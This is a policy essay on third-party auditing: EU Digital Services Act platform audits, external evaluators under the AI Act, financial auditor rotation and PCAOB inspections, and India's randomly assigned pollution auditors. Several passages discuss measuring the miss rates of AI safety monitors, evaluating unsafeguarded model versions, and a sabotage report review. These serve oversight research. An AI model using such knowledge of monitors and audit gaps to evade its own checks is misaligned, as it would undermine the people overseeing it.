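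Some of the changes are hard to attribute to the platforms. Wikipedia, which had the same auditor in both rounds, passed on all 77 applicable duties in the first and had the highest share of negative conclusions in the second. KPMG's method may exaggerate that share, because Wikipedia's auditor judged whole articles of the act and KPMG applied each verdict to every duty in the article. Even so, Wikipedia's compliance seems unlikely to have collapsed within a year, and a stricter reading of the law is a more plausible explanation.

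DSA Observatory's *DSA Audits* compared eight platforms on the rule that platforms must let influencers label their advertising. All eight passed, but the auditors interpreted the rule differently, and some checked it more carefully than others.

### What auditors declined to judge

The percentages in KPMG's comparison leave out the duties on which auditors reached no conclusion. Zornetta's table of the first round lists 110 such duties across the 19 services, more than the 93 that auditors found partly met or the 39 they found unmet. Auditors left 53 of the 110 undecided because the Commission was already investigating the company.

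EY skipped 14 provisions for Facebook on these grounds, and KPMG skipped six for TikTok. EY explained that the Commission might hold significant contrary evidence that the auditor had not seen. The European Contact Group, a coalition of large accounting firms, recommends this approach. Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, suspects that the firms also fear being sued or disciplined if the Commission later contradicts them.

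Holznagel thinks the practice has no legal basis. The delegated regulation gives the firms some support, since it lets an auditor explain why it could not reach a conclusion. But their reason would apply to any audit, because a regulator might always know something the auditor doesn't, and EY itself wrote that Facebook had cooperated fully. An auditor could give its view of the evidence it had and warn readers about the investigation. The practice also leaves no audit conclusion in the areas where a regulator has found the most cause for suspicion.

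The second large gap concerns the software itself. EY's report on YouTube gives no assurance on "the design, operation, and monitoring of the algorithmic systems", because algorithms may be biased or may not work as intended. KPMG and Deloitte made similar statements. These exclusions cover most of what a reader would want to know from an audit of monitoring.

### YouTube's error rate

The act requires companies to publish "indicators of the accuracy and the possible rate of error" of their automated moderation. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) warned that the act doesn't define "accuracy" and that accuracy is an unsuitable measure when harmful cases are rare. Later reporting templates are more specific, requiring companies to give "the accuracy, precision and recall for automatically removed content", as quoted in *Accounting for Trust and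 Safety* (2026), and to describe how they calculated the figures. Recall is the share of harmful items the software catches, or one minus the miss rate.

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) compared the results and found that most platforms reported nearly perfect scores. YouTube reported nearly perfect recall for advertisements but nearly zero for videos and other content from users. Taken at face value, the second figure would mean that YouTube's software misses almost everything harmful that users post.

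The template's wording offers another explanation, because recall can't be calculated from removed content alone. Suppose users upload 1,000 harmful videos, and the software removes 500 videos, of which 450 are harmful. Its precision is 90%. A company that looks only at the removed videos can report 100% recall, because the software caught all 450 harmful videos among them. A company that counts all 1,000 harmful videos has to report 45%. If the software also flagged 500 other harmful videos for a person to review, recall for automatic removals would still be 45%, although the software had found 95% of the harmful videos.

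YouTube's figure could therefore reflect a broad definition or heavy use of human reviewers, and its competitors' figures could reflect a narrow definition. A reader who assumed they all measured the same thing might conclude that the most candid company had the worst monitor.

An auditor could settle this by drawing its own sample of videos, including ones that YouTube left up, and judging each of them. In the first round of audits, according to Zornetta, most auditors instead checked such reports by reading documents, interviewing staff and comparing samples of the published figures with the company's internal data. These checks can catch copying and calculation errors, but they can't show whether the company's staff labelled the videos correctly or looked at any videos that the software had passed.

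EY's first audit found that YouTube complied with the basic duty to publish a moderation report, which includes the error rate. EY gave no assurance on how the algorithms worked, so this finding mostly concerns the report. The audit also predates the template, so it is not evidence for or against the later recall figure.

These limited checks still found many problems. Deloitte applied the online shop Zalando's own methods to Zalando's data and got numbers that differed from the published ones. Deloitte could not verify LinkedIn's report because LinkedIn had no documented list of the systems that produced it. FTI found X's report non-compliant partly because it left out error rates. KPMG found that some companies passed in the second round even though the comments on them noted missing accuracy and error figures, so the same omission can apparently lead to different verdicts.

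Auditors also missed a discrepancy between two public records that researchers noticed without any special access. Platforms must send the Commission's database a statement of reasons for each removal or restriction, noting whether software made the decision. X's report listed 19,828 automated actions for breaches of its terms, but the database contained no statement in which X reported using automation. FTI found X compliant with the duty to submit statements.

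### X changes its auditor

FTI was otherwise the strictest auditor of the first round. It judged X on duties that the Commission was investigating, and was the only auditor to reach negative conclusions on how a company assessed and reduced the wider risks of its service. For example, it found that X had not properly examined how its recommendation and moderation systems affected those risks.

A company that receives recommendations must publish a response and justify any it rejects. X rejected FTI's recommendations on risk, citing the Commission's investigation and the chance that the Commission would disagree with FTI. It then replaced FTI with BDO, which belongs to the European Contact Group and declined to judge the matters under investigation. Auditors rated X non-compliant on nine duties in the first round and on none in the second. The overall audit opinion in the second round was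 still negative, which KPMG attributes to the number of open investigations.

Albert asks whether the audits have already been captured. X's switch from FTI to another auditor hints at this, but X may have had other reasons, and the new auditor isn't necessarily worse. FTI also gained a client in the second round, when AliExpress, the only other original service to change auditors, moved to it from KPMG. FTI also audits Pornhub, and in 2026 it rated the site non-compliant on protecting minors for the second year in a row, according to *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* (Scott and Jahangir, 2026).

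The ten-year limit does not prevent a switch like X's because it sets only a maximum term for auditors. A minimum term would make such a switch harder.

### Criticism and replies

*Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík et al., 2026) traces many of these weaknesses to methods that the firms brought from financial auditing. Inspecting a document or interviewing a manager can show that a control existed on the day of the visit. That works reasonably well for an accounts department's approval process, which stays the same until someone changes it, but much less well for software that changes often and responds differently to each user.

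A company's explanations of its own software can also be wrong. Solarova and colleagues cite a study in which TikTok explained some recommendations by saying that the user had commented on similar videos. This explanation appeared on 34% of the videos shown to accounts that had never commented on anything. Solarova and colleagues want auditors to create simulated users and record how the system treats them. Holznagel proposes sending a platform a large batch of reports about illegal posts and timing the responses, as German evaluators did under an earlier national law. Both methods resemble seeded tests and do not rely on the company's own account of its system.

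The auditors' main defence is that their contracts limited what they could judge. EY's agreement with Meta excluded opinions on legal interpretation and left Meta to define ambiguous terms. Before the Commission settled the rules, accounting firms had also complained to it that the draft was unclear about the standard they had to meet. This is a fair defence of the first round of audits, because there was no agreed standard for a good risk assessment, and a firm that invented its own could expect a dispute with its client. The defence is much weaker for error rates, because auditors can count mistakes in a sample of posts without developing a new interpretation of the law.

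The Commission describes audits as one source of evidence among several. According to Albert, at the end of 2025 it had not formally addressed the auditors' refusal to judge matters under investigation. It has shown more interest in the moderation figures. The European Commission's *Workshop on transparency obligations for content moderation under the Digital Services Act* (2026) records that it met platforms and national regulators on 2 December 2026 to discuss the moderation reports and the database.

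### Audits and the Commission's own decisions

The Commission investigates independently and can fine companies, while an auditor can only publish its opinion. But the Commission is slow. According to KPMG, by January 2026 the Commission had sent 58 requests for information since the act took effect. These had led to 15 investigations. The Commission had concluded three of them, two with binding promises from the company and one with a fine.

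The Commission opened its case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later for breaking transparency rules, including the rule on giving researchers access to public data. FTI's audit, published in 2024, had found X compliant with that rule, although the Commission had already issued preliminary charges on it. The same audit reported negative findings on X's handling of risk, and the Commission had still not decided that part of its case when it issued the fine.

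KPMG's 2024 audit of AliExpress found no duty that the company had failed outright, but left 19 undecided because of investigations. In 2026 the Commission fined AliExpress €550 million over the sale of illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In November 2026 the European Commission (2026) announced a preliminary finding against TikTok. KPMG had also given no view on the duties for which TikTok was under investigation.

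These cases can't show how accurate the auditors are. The best test would be to compare their verdicts with the Commission's later decisions, but the accounting firms have declined to give verdicts on most of the duties where that would be possible.

### External evaluators of AI models

The Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), so OpenAI will have to hire a DSA auditor. The first audited period starts four months after the Commission notifies the company, and the report is due within a year after that, so it should be ready around the end of 2027. The audit may be narrower than those of social networks. Auditors decided that the duty to break down accuracy by language did not apply to Google Search and Bing, and it is unclear how much of ChatGPT's monitoring of private conversations counts as part of a search engine.

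A separate EU law, the AI Act, covers AI models. The Commission's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gives companies a way to show that they comply with the act. Signing is voluntary, and Meta declined. The code's safety chapter applies to models that could cause large-scale harm. The act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

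Companies that sign promise to have qualified independent outsiders evaluate such a model, in addition to their own tests. A company can skip the outside evaluation only if the model is "similarly safe" to one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early, for instance with a public call open for 20 working days, and could not appoint anyone suitable. In the second case, it must allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

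The first exception is sensible for minor updates, but the company makes the comparison itself. The second reflects a shortage of evaluators, but it also weakens the company's reason to offer good terms, since a poor offer could attract no candidates. The Commission could reduce this risk by asking to see the offer and the replies.

The code asks companies to give outside evaluators free access to their most capable models after release, including the versions with the fewest safeguards, and not to retaliate against them for their research. Access to those versions would help evaluators learn what a model can do once someone gets past its monitor. To measure the monitor's miss rate, they would also need the version with its safeguards on, and preferably the monitor's scores. The code doesn't require a yearly audit of either error rate, and it doesn't limit how long an evaluator may serve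 the same company.

The AI Act's duties for these models have applied since August 2025, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market when the duties began. The Commission can also demand access to a model and appoint independent experts to evaluate it, and the company would have no say in who they are.

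## Financial auditing and the rotation of auditors

The ten-year limit on the auditors of online platforms resembles an older EU rule for the auditors of company accounts. In financial auditing, as under the American AI rules of 2026, the company hires and pays its own auditor. Lawmakers have spent more than twenty years trying to correct the conflict of interest this creates, and researchers have measured the effects of some of their remedies.

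### Arthur Andersen and Enron

A company's managers prepare its accounts, and an outside accounting firm checks them. The auditors start by working out where errors or fraud are most likely. They test the company's controls, such as a rule that someone other than the employee making a purchase must approve the payment. They also compare a sample of transactions with invoices, contracts and bank records, and question the managers' estimates, such as how many customers will never pay. Finally, the firm gives an opinion on whether the accounts are free of serious errors.

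Investors and lenders rely on the auditor's opinion, but the auditor depends on the fee the company pays. The traditional defense of this arrangement is that an accounting firm also depends on its reputation. Investors won't trust the opinion of a firm known to be lenient, and they can sue a firm that misled them.

Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, had a reputation to protect when it audited the energy company Enron. Enron used partnerships to keep debts and losses out of its accounts, and Andersen approved the accounts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen $25 million for the audit and $27 million for consulting and other work. Together these fees were under 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose Enron. But they mattered far more to its Houston office and to the partner in charge of the audit. When Carl Bass, an Andersen specialist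 on accounting rules, objected to some of Enron's methods, Enron complained about him and Andersen took him off its Enron work.

Enron went bankrupt in December 2001. Staff at its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had destroyed Enron documents that autumn, and a jury convicted the firm of obstructing justice in 2002. The Supreme Court overturned the verdict in 2005, but by then Andersen had lost its clients and nearly all its staff. The risk of such a collapse had not been enough to make the audit strict. A partner who refuses a big client's demands may lose the client within weeks, while a bad audit may take years to come to light.

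### What the Sarbanes-Oxley Act changed

Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which requires each listed company to have an audit committee of independent directors, who choose, pay and oversee the auditor in place of the managers. The act also bans auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, such as designing the accounting systems they would later check.

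The partner who leads an audit and the partner who reviews it must both step down after five years and stay off that client's audit for another five. Earlier professional rules allowed up to seven years and required only two away, according to *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017). The accounting firm can keep auditing the same client indefinitely.

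The act's largest innovation was the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a non-profit body that inspects the auditors of listed companies and can punish them. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, appoints the board's five members and approves its budget. Listed companies and brokers fund the board through a compulsory fee, as CFO Dive explains, so an accounting firm that dislikes an inspection can't withhold the PCAOB's funding.

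These reforms moved the choice of auditor from managers to directors, but the company still chooses its own auditor. In the Gujarat experiment on pollution audits, researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random.

### Replacing the whole firm

In 2014 the EU decided to require rotation of accounting firms as well as partners. Banks, insurers and listed companies must change firms after ten years, according to FM magazine's *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU* (2014). A company can extend this to 20 years if it puts the audit out to bid, or to 24 if two or more firms share the work. Member states can set stricter rules. Board Agenda's *Europe's new experiment* (2017) reported that Poland allowed only five years, with no extension. Elsewhere the ten-year limit is less strict than it appears, because the existing auditor can win the bidding and stay for 20 years.

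The PCAOB had considered a similar rule in August 2011. Its inspectors kept finding audits in which auditors had accepted managers' explanations without enough evidence, although partners had been rotating every five years for most of a decade. The 100 largest listed companies had kept the same audit firm for an average of about 28 years. The board asked whether limiting the firm's term would make auditors more sceptical.

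The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) received more than 600 letters about requiring companies to rotate audit firms, and most opposed the idea. Companies and accounting firms objected that a new auditor would cost more and know less about the company. Some large companies also had few alternatives, since they were already buying consulting from the other big firms that could audit them. In July 2013 the House of Representatives voted 321 to 62 to forbid the PCAOB from requiring firm rotation. The Senate never passed the bill, but the PCAOB had dropped the idea by early 2014.

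Mandatory rotation faced strong political opposition, and the evidence for it was thin. *The audit mandatory rotation rule* (Cameran, Negri and Pettinicchio, 2015) reviewed the research and found no proof that the benefits outweighed the costs. The review appeared in a journal from an institute of EY, which stood to lose long-standing clients under the rule, but later studies haven't clearly contradicted it.

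### Five years with one partner

Gipper and colleagues used confidential PCAOB data on 3,333 clients of the six largest American accounting firms from 2008 to 2014. The five-year limit accounted for 62% of the 3,852 partner changes. Nobody can observe audit quality directly, so they used several indirect measures, including errors that companies later corrected, failures that inspectors found, and unusually large accruals. Accruals are the part of profit that hasn't yet arrived or left as cash, and managers can manipulate them because many are estimates.

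If partners became too friendly with their clients, audit quality should have fallen during the five years. Gipper and colleagues found no decline on average. Their test could have detected a yearly change in accruals of less than 0.1% of a company's assets.

Companies did announce more corrections of past accounts in the first two years after a partner change. Mistakes in the new accounts didn't become rarer, so the new partners were apparently finding old errors without preventing new ones. *U.S. Audit Partner Rotations* (Laurion, Lawrence and Ryans, 2017) identified partners from companies' published correspondence with the SEC and found the same pattern.

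A smaller study was less favourable to rotation. Kuang and colleagues searched 1.3 million company filings and found 171 partner changes that companies attributed to the five-year limit. According to CPA Practice Advisor's *Should U.S. Broaden Mandate on Auditor Rotation?* (2020), they saw no improvement afterwards and some evidence of more serious misstatements in the first year or two. They urged caution because serious misstatements are rare, so the 171 cases included few.

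Partner rotation at least costs little. In a partner's first year, fees were about 1.4% lower and hours worked about 2.2% higher than in the third. For large clients, firms often had the next partner shadow the outgoing one before the change, which probably preserves much of the knowledge that rotation would otherwise lose. Shadowing may also explain why the benefits of rotation are small, since the new partner is likely to adopt some of the outgoing partner's assumptions.

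The lack of a decline over five years could mean that partners don't become lenient, which would make the limit unnecessary. It could also mean that they would become lenient later, and that the limit works by removing them in time. The American data can't show which explanation is right, because nearly every lead partner leaves by the fifth year.

Many partners left their audits even earlier. When no retirement, promotion or similar reason explained the early change, inspectors had been about 14 percentage points more likely to find a severe failure in the partner's last year on the audit. Accounting firms seem to take some partners off audits that have gone badly. A compulsory rotation rule can't single out those partners, because it removes good and bad partners on the same schedule.

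### What Italy's auditors charged and found

Since 1975, Italy has required companies to change their accounting firm. Auditors served three-year terms, which the company could renew twice, for a maximum of nine years. Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are there adverse consequences of mandatory auditor rotation?*, compared audits at different points in this cycle.

Outgoing audit firms charged 7% more than normal in their final year. Their replacements charged 16% less in the first year while working 17% more hours, or about 28% less per hour, but later raised their fees by more than enough to recover the discount. Cameran and colleagues found no sign that departing auditors stopped making an effort, which critics had feared. They did find that the quality of audited earnings was lower in the first three years after a change than in later years.

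This is the best evidence that firm rotation loses useful knowledge. The discount also means that a new auditor needs to keep the client long enough to recover the money it gave up in its first years, so it could be especially reluctant to offend the client.

Cameran, Prencipe and Trombetta (2016), in *Mandatory Audit Firm Rotation and Audit Quality*, explained the Italian cycle differently. An auditor in its first or second term hopes for renewal, but one in its third term knows it has to leave. They found that auditors became less willing to accept optimistic profits in the last term. If this is because the client could no longer offer renewal, rotation improves the final years of an auditor's engagement.

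Both studies found that late audits were better than early ones, but they give different explanations. An auditor in its eighth year knows more and also has less to gain from pleasing the client. Researchers could separate these explanations by checking when audits improve. Learning should produce most of the gain in the first few years, while no longer having a renewal to win should produce a jump in the seventh.

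If the second explanation is right, a single long term that nobody can renew or cancel would be better than three renewable ones. The auditor would have time to learn and would not have to campaign for reappointment. Such a contract could suit AI companies, whose systems take months to understand, as long as the regulator could still remove an incompetent auditor.

### Evidence from the rest of Europe

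European auditors must list "key audit matters", the parts of the accounts that needed the most attention. Federsel (2024), in *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations*, found that these lists changed considerably after a company changed accounting firms but only slightly after a change of partner. Firms standardise their methods, so a new partner from the same firm tends to examine the same areas. The larger change after firm rotation shows that a new firm reviews the accounts more independently than a new partner does, though its list isn't necessarily better.

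Results were less encouraging in the Netherlands, where first-year audits were more likely to contain errors, although many Dutch auditors came to support the rotation rule. Pettinicchio (2020), in *Empirical evidence*, points out that requiring both kinds of rotation could give auditors less reason to learn about a client they will soon lose.

Firm rotation was also meant to weaken the dominance of the largest firms, but *A decade of EU audit reform* by Thomadakis (2025) reports that the number of auditors and accounting firms has fallen significantly and the market remains concentrated. Rotation doesn't necessarily help small competitors. *Auditor Concentration after a Regulatory Experiment* explains that more contracts come up for bidding, but firms with more resources may be better at winning them.

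Rotation alone may not have caused the fall in the number of firms. The rotation rule took effect in 2016 together with a ban on many consulting services and a cap on fees for the rest, as EUTRUST's *Did EU Audit Reform Deliver?* describes. A simple comparison of the years before and after 2016 would mix the effects of all these rules.

### How far design explains the disagreements

Some of the conflict between studies disappears when studies of partner rotation are separated from studies of firm rotation. A new partner in the same firm inherits its files, staff and methods, while a new firm starts with much less. The benefits and losses from changing only the partner should therefore be small, and in most studies they are.

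American companies rarely change audit firms, and usually do so by choice. Gipper and colleagues studied 431 of these changes. Their estimates imply that, in the new firm's first year, fees were about 15% lower and inspectors were about 14 percentage points more likely to find a failure. The extra risk was gone by the fourth year. This resembles the Italian result, which makes it more believable that new audit firms struggle at first. But an American company that changes auditors may already be in trouble, which could account for some of the failures.

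The same problem affects the evidence that new audit firms find old errors. The PCAOB's *Data Points* reports that 29% of companies announcing a major correction between 2005 and 2024 had changed auditors in the previous year, compared with an average of 11% of companies overall. The new auditors may have discovered the errors, or the companies may have been arguing with their old auditors about those accounts.

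The apparent effect of partner tenure also depends on statistical controls. In the simplest analysis by Gipper and colleagues, accruals improved as partners stayed longer, which would count against rotation, but the effect disappeared once they controlled for each client's risk, its business and how long the accounting firm had audited it. Some earlier studies with fewer controls or smaller samples may have reported differences between clients as effects of tenure.

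The most important limitation of these studies is that they mostly compare early and late years under a rule that already limits the auditor's term. Better statistics wouldn't remove this limitation. Data from Italy's nine-year cycle can't show how strict an auditor would be after 28 years with one company. Comparing years within a term would also miss any extra care that auditors take throughout the term because a successor will read their files.

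When an AI company's monitors are first audited, the audit quality lost while a new auditor learns the systems should count for more than the risk that the auditor slowly grows too close to the company. If auditors need three years to understand a client's accounts, replacing them every three years would be a poor idea, and AI systems change faster than accounts. Changing the lead auditor every few years, with a period in which the old and new leads work together, seems a sensible minimum. Also replacing the whole audit organisation, at longer intervals, would add a more independent check, but only if there are enough competent successors.

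### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB reviews auditors' work whether or not a new auditor takes over. It inspects firms with more than 100 listed clients every year, in practice the six largest, and the others at least once every three years. It selects most audits because they appear risky and some at random. Its staff then read the auditor's files to check whether the evidence supported the opinion.

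Part I.A of an inspection report contains the most serious published findings, which are that the auditor gave an opinion without enough evidence. The accounts may still have been correct, just as a monitor that was switched off for a month may have missed nothing.

*Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) gives the latest figures, which the PCAOB published in August 2026. The years are inspection years.

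| Share of inspected audits with a Part I.A deficiency | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| These "Big Four" combined | 26% | 20% | 8% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The PCAOB looks for risky audits to inspect, so these rates don't estimate the share of all audits that are deficient. A change in how it selects audits could also change the rates even if the auditors' work stayed the same. Publishing a separate rate for the randomly chosen audits would help, though few of them would come from any one firm.

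The inspections still give outsiders a comparable yearly measure of each auditor's mistakes, which the European platform audits lack. BDO's 86% would have been hard to discover from its clients' reports. *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026), from the audit industry's own association, the Center for Audit Quality, cautions that the findings aren't a comprehensive assessment of a firm. That's fair, but a client choosing an auditor would surely want to know the findings.

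### KPMG gets the list in advance

An inspection is only informative if the firm doesn't know which audits the inspectors will choose. In 2015 KPMG, whose inspection results had been poor, hired Brian Sweet from the PCAOB's inspection staff. He brought confidential information about which KPMG audits the board planned to inspect. Over the next two years, KPMG obtained further lists of planned inspections through Jeffrey Wada, a PCAOB employee who was hoping for a job at the firm.

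KPMG staff used the lists to go back over the chosen audits and improve the files before the inspectors arrived. The scheme ended in early 2017, after a KPMG partner was told that her audit was on the list and reported it. KPMG dismissed those involved, and in 2019 it paid the SEC a $50 million penalty that also covered staff cheating on training exams.

Suppose a firm does 1,000 audits, of which 20% are deficient, and inspectors choose a representative sample of 64. They should find about 13 deficient audits. If the firm learns before the inspection which audits were chosen and repairs half of the deficient ones, its published deficiency rate falls to 10%, while about 19% of all its audits are still deficient.

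Better secrecy would have helped, but KPMG's job offers were a large part of the problem. Sweet went straight from inspecting KPMG to working for it, and Wada wanted to follow. A cooling-off period would have made inspectors much less useful to the firm, because the lists of audits to be inspected go out of date within a year. A second team choosing a few extra audits at the last minute would also have exposed the gap between the files KPMG had prepared and the rest.

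### A regulator under political pressure

In 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that provision. The SEC then replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. The PCAOB's budget fell by 9.4%, from $399.7 million in 2025 to $362.1 million in 2026, and its chair's pay fell by 52%, according to King & Spalding's *PCAOB Approves Budget Decrease for 2026* (2025).

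The inspection results improved sharply in the same period. George Kramer, who spent 12 years as a lawyer at the PCAOB, doubts that better auditing explains all of the improvement. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), he calculates that a fall as large as EY's would happen by chance once in 6,000 times. If the trend since 2022 had simply continued, the Big Four's combined rate would have been about 17% instead of 8%.

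Kramer suspects that the PCAOB or the SEC removed some of the inspectors' findings. Firms see a draft report and have 30 days to challenge it. In 2025 all four reports carried the same date, but in 2026 the dates ranged from 21 May for Deloitte and KPMG to 22 July for EY, which would fit a dispute over EY's report. The PCAOB's chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY, and neither body has said whether the three stayed out of EY's case. Kramer concedes that he is speculating, because the law keeps the process secret.

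EY credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. There are other reasons to be careful with Kramer's argument. According to Thomson Reuters' *Preliminary inspection results show improvement for large audit firms this year* (2025), the Big Four's rate was only 12% in 2020 before rising to 26% in 2022, so a low rate isn't unprecedented. The PCAOB also still finds many faults elsewhere, including deficiencies in 66% of the brokerage audits it inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026).

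The Big Four's deficiency rate fell by about 60% in a single year, compared with 43% at BDO and 31% at Grant Thornton. Favouritism towards the largest firms could explain the difference, but so could their larger budgets for improvement. The 2020 figure is also ambiguous, because the SEC replaced most of the board in 2021 and the rate rose under the new members. Either stricter inspections or worse audits could have caused that rise.

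Comparing the draft reports with the final ones would largely settle the matter. Kramer points out that accounting firms are free to show their drafts to clients' audit committees, which could ask to see them. A better permanent rule would be to publish the inspectors' original finding beside the final version whenever the board changes one, as METR did with its two reviews of Anthropic's sabotage report.

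Other checks on auditors are getting weaker. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that the PCAOB has proposed no longer requiring the largest firms to have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls. The PCAOB also planned to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*). Its inspectors will focus more on firms' quality-control systems, which could catch faults that affect many audits. But if they read fewer individual audit files as a result, outsiders will find it harder to tell whether those systems work.

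The PCAOB is well protected from the firms it inspects but poorly protected from the SEC. Its members have fixed terms, but since a 2010 Supreme Court decision, the SEC has been able to dismiss them at will. Brundage and colleagues want a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI, and a body with the same design would have the same weakness. A guaranteed budget and a duty to publish any findings that are overruled would make political interference harder or at least visible. The PCAOB has neither, and its $350 million budget for 2027 still needs the SEC's approval (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*).

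## Randomly assigned pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 2009 the pollution regulator of Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, began a two-year experiment in which about half of a group of factories could no longer choose or pay their own auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that these factories' auditors then told the truth far more often and that the dirtiest of the factories cut their pollution.

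### Audits that cost less than the measurements

The audits began after farmers sued the state in 1995 over factories that dumped waste into an irrigation canal, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a brief from 3ie, which helped fund the experiment. The High Court ordered yearly outside audits of heavily polluting plants. Each plant hired an audit firm, which visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

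The safeguards required auditors to hold technical degrees and get a new certificate every two years, and the board could strike them off for false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, a much tighter limit than the EU sets for company accounts, but a plant that had to change firms could pick another lenient one.

A proper audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, or $800 at the time. Plants paid 24,000 on average, and reportedly as little as 10,000 for some reports. At those prices, many auditors can't have taken all the readings.

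The board didn't trust the audit reports enough to base strong sanctions on them (Greenstone 2013). Factory owners asked the High Court to abolish the audits because the board ignored the reports. The court refused and told the board to use the data, according to CAIN India.

### A lottery, a flat fee and a second visit

The experiment covered all 473 small and medium-sized plants that needed an audit in the Ahmedabad and Surat regions. Most were textile factories. The researchers chose 233 plants at random for the new system and left 240 under the old one.

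Under the new system, a lottery decided which auditor each plant had to use. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit. Staff from engineering colleges then back-checked a random fifth of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places. The colleges had no stake in the result, because the rules barred them from auditing plants of this class. Auditors knew about the back-checks but not which plants the colleges would visit.

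In the second year, the fee also depended on accuracy. For each pollutant, the researchers subtracted the back-check reading from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the back-check readings. This put all the pollutants on one scale, and the researchers averaged the results into a single score. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per plant, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average fee was still 45,000.

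Late in the second year, the colleges also took unannounced readings at plants under the old system, which let the researchers compare audit reports with the colleges' readings in both groups.

### Readings just under the limit

The clearest results are for particulates, the soot and dust from boiler chimneys, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% did. Most of the auditors' readings fell in a narrow band just below the limit.

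| Particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

The back-checks didn't show the same cluster, which means the auditors were making numbers up. If plants had spent just enough on filters to comply, or officials had set the limit at a level that most plants already met, the cluster would have appeared in the back-checks too.

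Some invented readings made plants look dirtier than they were. The back-checks found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported, probably because it was cheaper for auditors to write down a figure just under the limit than to measure and document a low one. Everyone knew the limit, so auditors could choose such a figure without measuring anything.

A regulator can look for clusters of results just below a legal limit without visiting any plants. If a law capped the miss rate of AI monitors at 5% and most audits reported 4.8%, the regulator should be suspicious and check, but the cluster would not prove fraud, since companies could honestly have tuned their monitors to pass. Dishonest auditors could also learn to spread their invented figures more widely. Independent measurement is better protection than keeping the limit secret, which would be unfair to the companies that have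 to meet it.

### How far the reports and the pollution changed

Across all pollutants, 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed a plant within the limit. The new system reduced this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%.

Nine of 42 audit firms in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second, worked under both systems at once. These firms reported violations more often at plants they were assigned to by lottery than at plants that had hired them. The improvement therefore didn't come from more honest firms joining the scheme.

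Advance notice of the audits can explain only a small part of the result. Plants knew the dates and could have run their filters properly for the day, which would make a truthful audit look false beside an unannounced back-check. But plants in both groups had this warning, and the gap between audits and back-checks was far smaller under the new system.

When the researchers measured pollution again about six months after the last audits, it was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average at plants under the new system. Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. J-PAL, the research network to which the four economists belong, summarizes the results in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*. The summary reports a 28% cut in "air and water pollutants", which overstates the evidence on air.

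The average also depends heavily on a few extremely dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11. They have good reasons to think the extreme readings were real, including those plants' records of violations, but the size of the fall is much less certain than the improvement in honesty.

The lottery also didn't make more plants submit an audit report. In both groups, roughly 30% of plants submitted none in a typical year, and the dirtiest may have been among them.

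### Why only the dirtiest plants cleaned up

The share of readings within the legal limit barely rose. Nearly all the reduction came from plants in roughly the top fifth for pollution, because plants slightly over the limit had little to fear from a truthful report. When the board's own inspectors found a plant less than 1.5 times over the limit, the board threatened closure or cut off the utilities in under 10% of cases. It did so in more than 70% of cases when they found a plant above ten times the limit.

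The board was a fairly tough regulator. In the year before the experiment, it had disconnected about 10% of the plants from their utilities at least once. If it had never punished anyone, the same reform might have produced accurate reports without reducing pollution. An AI company that expects no penalty for a high miss rate would likewise have little reason to lower it, unless the report was public and customers or insurers reacted.

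### Which of the changes mattered

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because 473 plants were too few to test each one separately. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would attract business even if auditors were paid from a central pool. An assigned auditor who was paid too little might skip the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could take the higher fee and also accept a bribe.

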